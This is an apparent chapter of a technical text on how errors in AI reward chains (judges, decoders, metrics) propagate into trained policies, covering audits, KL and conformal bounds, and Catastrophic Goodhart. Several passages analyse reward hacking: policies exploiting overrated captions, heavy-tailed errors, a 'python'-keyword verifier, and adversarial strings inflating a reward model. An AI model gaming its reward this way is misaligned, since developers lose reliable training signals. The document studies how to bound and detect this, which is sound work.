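An error rate depends on both the chain and the captions it scored. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the generator changes but the judge doesn't. They trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. All nine combinations of judge model and training method did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers.

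Training a policy on the chain's output can cause a larger change, and a rising exploitation rate, described earlier, is one possible sign of it. The most informative new labels come from asking people to compare the current policy's captions with the original model's captions for the same photographs. If the chain ranks the new caption higher in 80% of pairs but people prefer it in 50%, the rise in reward is not a real improvement. The developer should also label some pairs in which both captions come from the current policy, since GRPO makes that kind of comparison. With 400 labels before training and 400 later, a fall in agreement from 60% to 50% exceeds the margin of error of about 7 points. With 100 each time, the margin is about 14 points, and the same fall could be chance.

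A sensible schedule has one audit before training, one early in training and one before release. Some signs justify an extra audit at once:

- The training reward keeps rising while the score from a second decoder or another independent measure stalls.
- Captions become much longer or shorter, or a phrase that used to be rare appears in many of them.
- The policy starts training on a new kind of picture or prompt.

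When the developer changes a component instead of the policy, the old human labels remain usable because they describe the captions, not the chain. The new version only has to score the same pairs again. Fiedler makes the same point about replacing a judge. A developer who keeps the labelled captions and photographs can therefore check later changes of decoder or metric without collecting new labels, until the policy's captions no longer resemble the stored ones.

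## Can the errors be bounded?

A bound on a chain's error rate is a limit that follows from stated conditions, so unlike an estimate from sampled pairs, it also holds for pairs that nobody has labelled. Some bounds are valid but useless, such as "the chain flips at most 100% of pairs". A bound is useful only if real chains meet its conditions and the limit is low enough to matter.

### A margin wide enough to trust

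Suppose a perfect decoder would draw the picture G*(y) from a caption y, while the real decoder draws G(y). Let D be a distance between pictures, so that lower is better, and suppose the two drawings are never more than δ apart. If D obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third picture is never shorter than the direct route, then

|D(x, G(y)) − D(x, G*(y))| ≤ D(G(y), G*(y)) ≤ δ.

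If the metric's distances are also off by up to m, each caption's score is off by at most δ + m. In the worst case, the errors shift the scores of a pair's two captions in opposite directions, and the margin is off by 2(δ + m). Any pair with a wider margin is therefore in the same order as under the ideal chain. With δ = 0.03 and m = 0.01, this holds for every pair with a margin above 0.08.

DreamSim's distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It represents each picture as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and computes distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Two steps of 45° have a length of 0.29 each, but the direct step of 90° has a length of 1, which is more than their sum. The angle does satisfy the inequality, and sorting by angle gives the same order as sorting by cosine, so a developer can convert the scores to angles without changing any label.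 The same conversion works for SBERT when it scores texts by cosine.

The size of δ is a more serious problem. If the scores in the snowy-square ranking are cosines, the best caption's redrawing (0.64) is about 50° from the photograph and the worst caption's (0.51) is about 59° from it. This pair has the largest gap of the 55, but δ + m must still be below about 4.6° to guarantee its order. Even with a perfect metric, the real decoder's pictures would then need a similarity of at least 0.997 to the ideal ones.

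Hallucination makes this unrealistic, because δ has to cover the decoder's worst mistake. If a decoder draws 99 captions almost perfectly but adds a crowd of people to the hundredth, that one error determines δ for all of them. The metric has the same problem, since m has to cover its worst misjudgement.

A weaker version allows for rare large errors. Suppose the error in a caption's score is at most L for 95% of captions. Then at most 10% of pairs contain a caption whose error exceeds L, even if the errors are correlated. So at most 10% of all pairs can be in the wrong order with a margin above 2L. Both versions compare the chain only with an ideal chain, whose scores can still differ from human judgments.

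### What the decoder never receives

Some errors are unavoidable however good the later components are. If two captions differ only after a decoder's 77-token limit, the decoder receives the same input for both, so the chain cannot reliably rank the better one higher. If it has to choose, it will be wrong half the time. When 20% of pairs differ only after the limit, at least 10% of all labels will be wrong on average, even if the chain orders every other pair correctly.

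This is a special case of the data processing inequality. Let W be the answer to "which caption is better?", T the shortened captions, Z the redrawings and L the label. Each step uses only the output of the one before, so

I(W; L) ≤ I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; T),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Later processing can lose information about W but never add any. For captions with identical openings, I(W; T) is zero, and so is everything after it.

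The inequality also limits chains that retain some information. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the error rate e must satisfy

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(W; L), with h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

A chain that retains 0.2 bits is wrong at least 24% of the time. The three-stage yes/no chain described earlier retained about 0.20 bits and was wrong 24.4% of the time, so its error rate was about as low as possible given the information it retained.

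*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if small changes to an input leave the first model's output unchanged, they also leave the output of the whole sequence unchanged. This helps when the change is a typing error, but it also means that a correct detail at token 90 can have no effect on the final output. The proof requires deterministic models, so it doesn't cover a decoder whose random seed varies.

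The 10% figure holds only if the chain must produce a preference for every pair. With a shared seed, identical openings give identical scores, and the labelling rule of Bahng and colleagues assigns no preference to an exact tie. The pair is therefore dropped from the data rather than labelled at random. Their captions also stop at 77 tokens, so this loss does not occur in their case.

Longer captions are more exposed to this error, but the strict bound probably applies to few pairs. It requires two captions with exactly the same opening, and captions sampled from a model usually diverge within a few words. The bound doesn't cover the more common case, in which the openings differ and the decisive detail comes later, because the chain might still choose correctly by luck or because better captions tend to have better openings.

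### How selection multiplies rare errors

Best-of-n selection turns a rare error into a common one. Suppose a share ε of the candidates are bad ones that the reward wrongly places above every good candidate. The developer can pick one only if at least one is among the n candidates. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

| Share of overrated candidates | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
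|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With pools of 250 captions, the size Bahng and colleagues used, one overrated caption in a thousand can spoil up to 22% of the selections.

The formula can fail if the draws are not independent, for example if the sampling method deliberately makes the candidates different from one another. A simpler limit, nε, holds in every case and is 25% here. The error rate can also vary widely between photographs without changing the average. Suppose 1% of captions are overrated for one photograph in ten, and none are overrated for the rest. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the developer picks a bad caption for up to 92% of the affected photographs, or about 9% of all photographs.

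It is also hard to show that ε is small. If people check 400 random captions and find no overrated ones, the 95% upper limit on ε is still about 0.75%. With n = 250, that limit gives a bound of 85%. Showing that ε is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no failures, and the result applies only to the generator that wrote those captions.

Repeated sampling also helps by making a good candidate more likely to appear. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) shows that the probability of getting only wrong answers falls exponentially with the number of independent attempts. A judge must then recognise a right answer, and its error rate also falls exponentially under a majority vote over independent calls. The second result is much harder to apply because a judge that accepts a particular wrong answer once will often accept it again, so its calls are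 not independent.

### How far training can move the error rate

Training also makes highly rewarded outputs more common, but developers often limit how far the policy can move from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average over the new policy's outputs of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π is the new policy and π₀ the starting model. Its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how much more common any kind of output can become, including captions that the chain overrates:

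new rate − old rate ≤ √(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats, the rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

Pinsker's inequality is especially loose for rare errors. The data processing inequality gives a sharper limit, because replacing each output with a yes or no to "is this overrated?" cannot increase the KL divergence. If the error rate starts at ε and ends at p, then

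p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≤ KL.

For an error that starts at 0.1%, the highest possible rates after training are:

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 39% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

Even the sharper bound weakens quickly as captions get longer, because the KL divergence adds up over their tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token is small, but over 200 tokens it comes to 2 nats.

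A KL penalty also differs from a fixed limit on KL divergence. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A policy that beats the starting model on this objective can gain at most 1 in reward, so its KL divergence is at most 1/β. With β = 0.01, this bound is 100 nats, far beyond the range in which either inequality is useful.

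Limiting the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for every output gives a better guarantee against rare errors. If no caption becomes more than ten times as probable as before, an error that started at 0.1% can reach at most 1%. The limit of nε for best-of-n follows in the same way, because selection makes no candidate more than n times as probable. Best-of-250 can move the outputs by about 4.5 nats, which is too far for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful limit, but the ratio still limits the same 0.1% error to 25%.

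### When a KL penalty fails altogether

These limits concern how often errors occur, but the average reward also depends on how large the errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no increase in average V.

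The proof uses a policy that produces extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one of every thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 1.5. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one of every million outputs, the average reward rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats, so no KL penalty of ordinary size would prevent this.

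If the probability of an error above t is instead e^(−t), a light tail, the same two changes each require about 1 nat of KL divergence, because errors of that size were almost impossible before. For light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and that the gain in average reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Light-tailed errors alone do not ensure that training improves quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. However, they expect real errors to violate independence. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution and errors occur only in outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mostly these outputs,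 so quality cannot keep rising.

The heavy-tail result proves that harmful policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, a search for high-scoring token strings raised the reward from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. The string it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might find worse cases.

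A raw redrawing chain avoids the extreme case because its similarity scores cannot exceed 1, and the weighted rubric reward has the same ceiling. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no such ceiling in its formula. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, one greatly overrated caption gets an advantage of at most 2.65, but the other seven then get about −0.38 each, so the real differences between them almost disappear.

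Capping the reward does not prevent ordinary exploitation. The verifier that accepted every response containing "python" never gave a reward above 1, but accuracy still collapsed.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The margin guarantee requires worst-case values for δ and m, which nobody knows. Conformal prediction instead uses a threshold measured on labelled examples. It requires the labelled examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Random draws from one fixed source meet this condition, which *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes informally as a distribution that stays the same across deployment environments and over time.

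For a caption chain, a developer could have people label 400 random pairs. The developer records the margin for each pair that the chain orders wrongly and zero for each pair that it orders correctly, then sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 381st as the threshold q. The probability that the chain orders a new pair from the same source wrongly with a margin above q is at most 5%. This holds for any decoder and metric, provided that the human labels are right.

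The guarantee does not mean that 95% of the pairs above q are in the right order. If only 10% of all pairs have margins above q, up to half of that 10% could be wrong. A developer who wants to train only on wide-margin pairs needs to measure the error rate among those pairs separately.

Guarantees for separate stages weaken when combined, for the same reason that errors build up along a chain. Three independent 90% guarantees all hold only 72.9% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure rate among the stages. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) instead takes the largest of the stages' error scores for each example and calibrates one threshold on it. If the largest score is below the threshold, so are the others, and the ordinary conformal guarantee covers the whole pipeline.

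Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns each a type. The target was 90%:

| Method | All stages within their thresholds | On the hardest fifth of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 86.5% | 30% |
| Bonferroni | 93.4% | 67% |
| One threshold for the largest score | 96.4% | 82% |

The last column shows that the guarantee applies only to the average, which easy examples can raise while hard ones stay below the target. With a target of 80%, Kotte's method reached only 76.6%. The theorem allows some variation between samples, but the shortfall is a reason to check the result on new data.

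Kotte's stage scores come from the probability that each model assigns to its own prediction, so a sentence counts as covered when the models are confident enough, even if they are wrong. A version for reward chains would have to compare each stage's output with a trusted answer.

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) uses true values for both stages. It measures the second model's error when that model receives the true intermediate value, and how much the error changes when it receives the first model's prediction instead. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the two. If each part stays below its threshold 95% of the time, the total stays below the sum of the thresholds at least 90% of the time. The method also shows which stage contributes more.

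In a redrawing chain, the intermediate value is a picture, and no caption has a single correct picture. People would have to produce a reference drawing for every calibration caption, as in the substitution test described earlier. Rubric chains are easier to calibrate because experts can supply the correct verdict for each criterion.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

Every policy update changes the distribution that the data is drawn from, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that this violates exchangeability.

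The ratio between new and old caption probabilities limits how much the errors can grow. Suppose the 5% guarantee held for pairs of captions from the starting model, and training made no caption more than four times as probable. For pairs with one old and one new caption, the 5% can grow to 20%. If both captions are new, the ratios multiply to 16, and the 5% can grow to 80%.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* deals with this by widening the safety threshold before each update, in proportion to how much the policy will change, and then recalibrating on new data. For captions, recalibrating requires new human labels, which is feasible a few times during a run but not at every update.

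Another approach reweights the old data, so if the new policy produces a calibration caption twice as often as the old one did, that caption counts twice as much. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any distribution, although the most general version requires far too much computation to be practical.

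Reweighting is still not enough if the developer uses the results to choose a policy. Among many candidate policies, the one with the lowest estimated risk is likely to be one whose risk the data understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration. They start from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and mix in the optimised policy through

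π_β(y|x) ∝ min(π(y|x), β·π₀(y|x)).

A small β keeps the result close to the safe policy, and a large β leaves the optimised policy almost unchanged. The method raises β step by step and stops before the reweighted risk, including an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the user's limit. The guarantee includes an extra term that grows with how much β would change if one calibration example were replaced.

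In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without the control, over 80% of its proposals were soon violating the constraints. With moderate control, violations stayed near the chosen limit and the best designs improved slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

To use this for captions, a developer would need the probability of each caption under both policies, which is available, and human judgements of which captions are bad. If the reward chain supplied those judgements, the method would control the rate of captions that the chain dislikes, and captions that the chain overrates would pass. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

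### Does any bound cover the whole chain?

No published result appears to bound the whole path from the errors of frozen components, through the preferences they produce, to the behaviour of a policy trained on them. The closest is by Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. Their models answer small subproblems, a fixed rule or a model combines the answers into a label for a larger problem, and the model then trains on that label. They prove that

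share of wrong labels ≤ share with any component error + share with a rule error,

where a rule error is a label that would be wrong even if every component were right. The reason is simple: if all the components are right, only the rule can be at fault. As noted earlier for chains in which errors never cancel, the first share is at most the sum of the components' separate error rates, even if the errors are correlated.

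Shin and colleagues checked this on labels with known answers:

| Task | Sum of component errors | Rule errors | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Python functions in sequence | 7.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Five text operations in sequence | 26.8% | 0% | 23.0% |
| Four shell commands in sequence | 32.3% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Adding long numbers block by block | not recorded | 83.3% | 83.5% |

In the addition task, the rule joined the sums of separate blocks and ignored digits carried from one block to the next. Better arithmetic within the blocks would not have fixed this error, just as a better decoder cannot make a redrawing chain reward a warning about poisonous mushrooms.

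The bound is close to the actual error rate in these sequences because nearly every component error makes the label wrong. It is much looser for questions that require several facts. For a 9-billion-parameter model answering four-step questions, the error rates of the steps add up to 105.5%, so the bound rules nothing out, yet only 29.5% of the labels were wrong. Part of the gap arises because the scoring was stricter about wording for steps than for final answers.

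A rubric chain would probably resemble the second case. Comparing two responses on ten criteria takes 20 verdicts. If each verdict has a 5% chance of error, the error rates sum to 100%, although most single errors would not change which response wins. For a redrawing chain, the sum is undefined without a standard for when a picture counts as wrong.

Shin and colleagues also show that, with enough data and successful training, a model trained on the labels has an error rate of at most twice the share of wrong labels. For the caption chain's disagreement rate of roughly 40%, that limit is 80%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. The limit falls below 50% only when fewer than 25% of the labels are wrong. It also doesn't explain why a reward model trained on the caption chain's labels was more accurate than the labels themselves, since that depends on which errors recur.

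The theorem covers a single round of supervised training on a fixed set of problems. Shin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning afterwards, but they rewarded the model for correct answers rather than for matching the composed labels, and they used no KL penalty. Their experiment therefore does not test what happens when a policy optimises against a faulty chain.

Other recent bounds limit how much a small change in the user's input can affect the final output. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this by combining limits for single layers into one inequality. Like the consistency checks described earlier, such a result can show that a chain is stable but not that its output is correct.

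*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) explains why separate guarantees are hard to combine. One may hold on average over possible training sets and another for each input, so combining them requires further assumptions. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty. A document retrieval guarantee, for example, assumes a fixed embedding model, but training that model with DPO changes which documents it retrieves. Freezing a reward chain's components avoids this problem, but the policy's captions still change.
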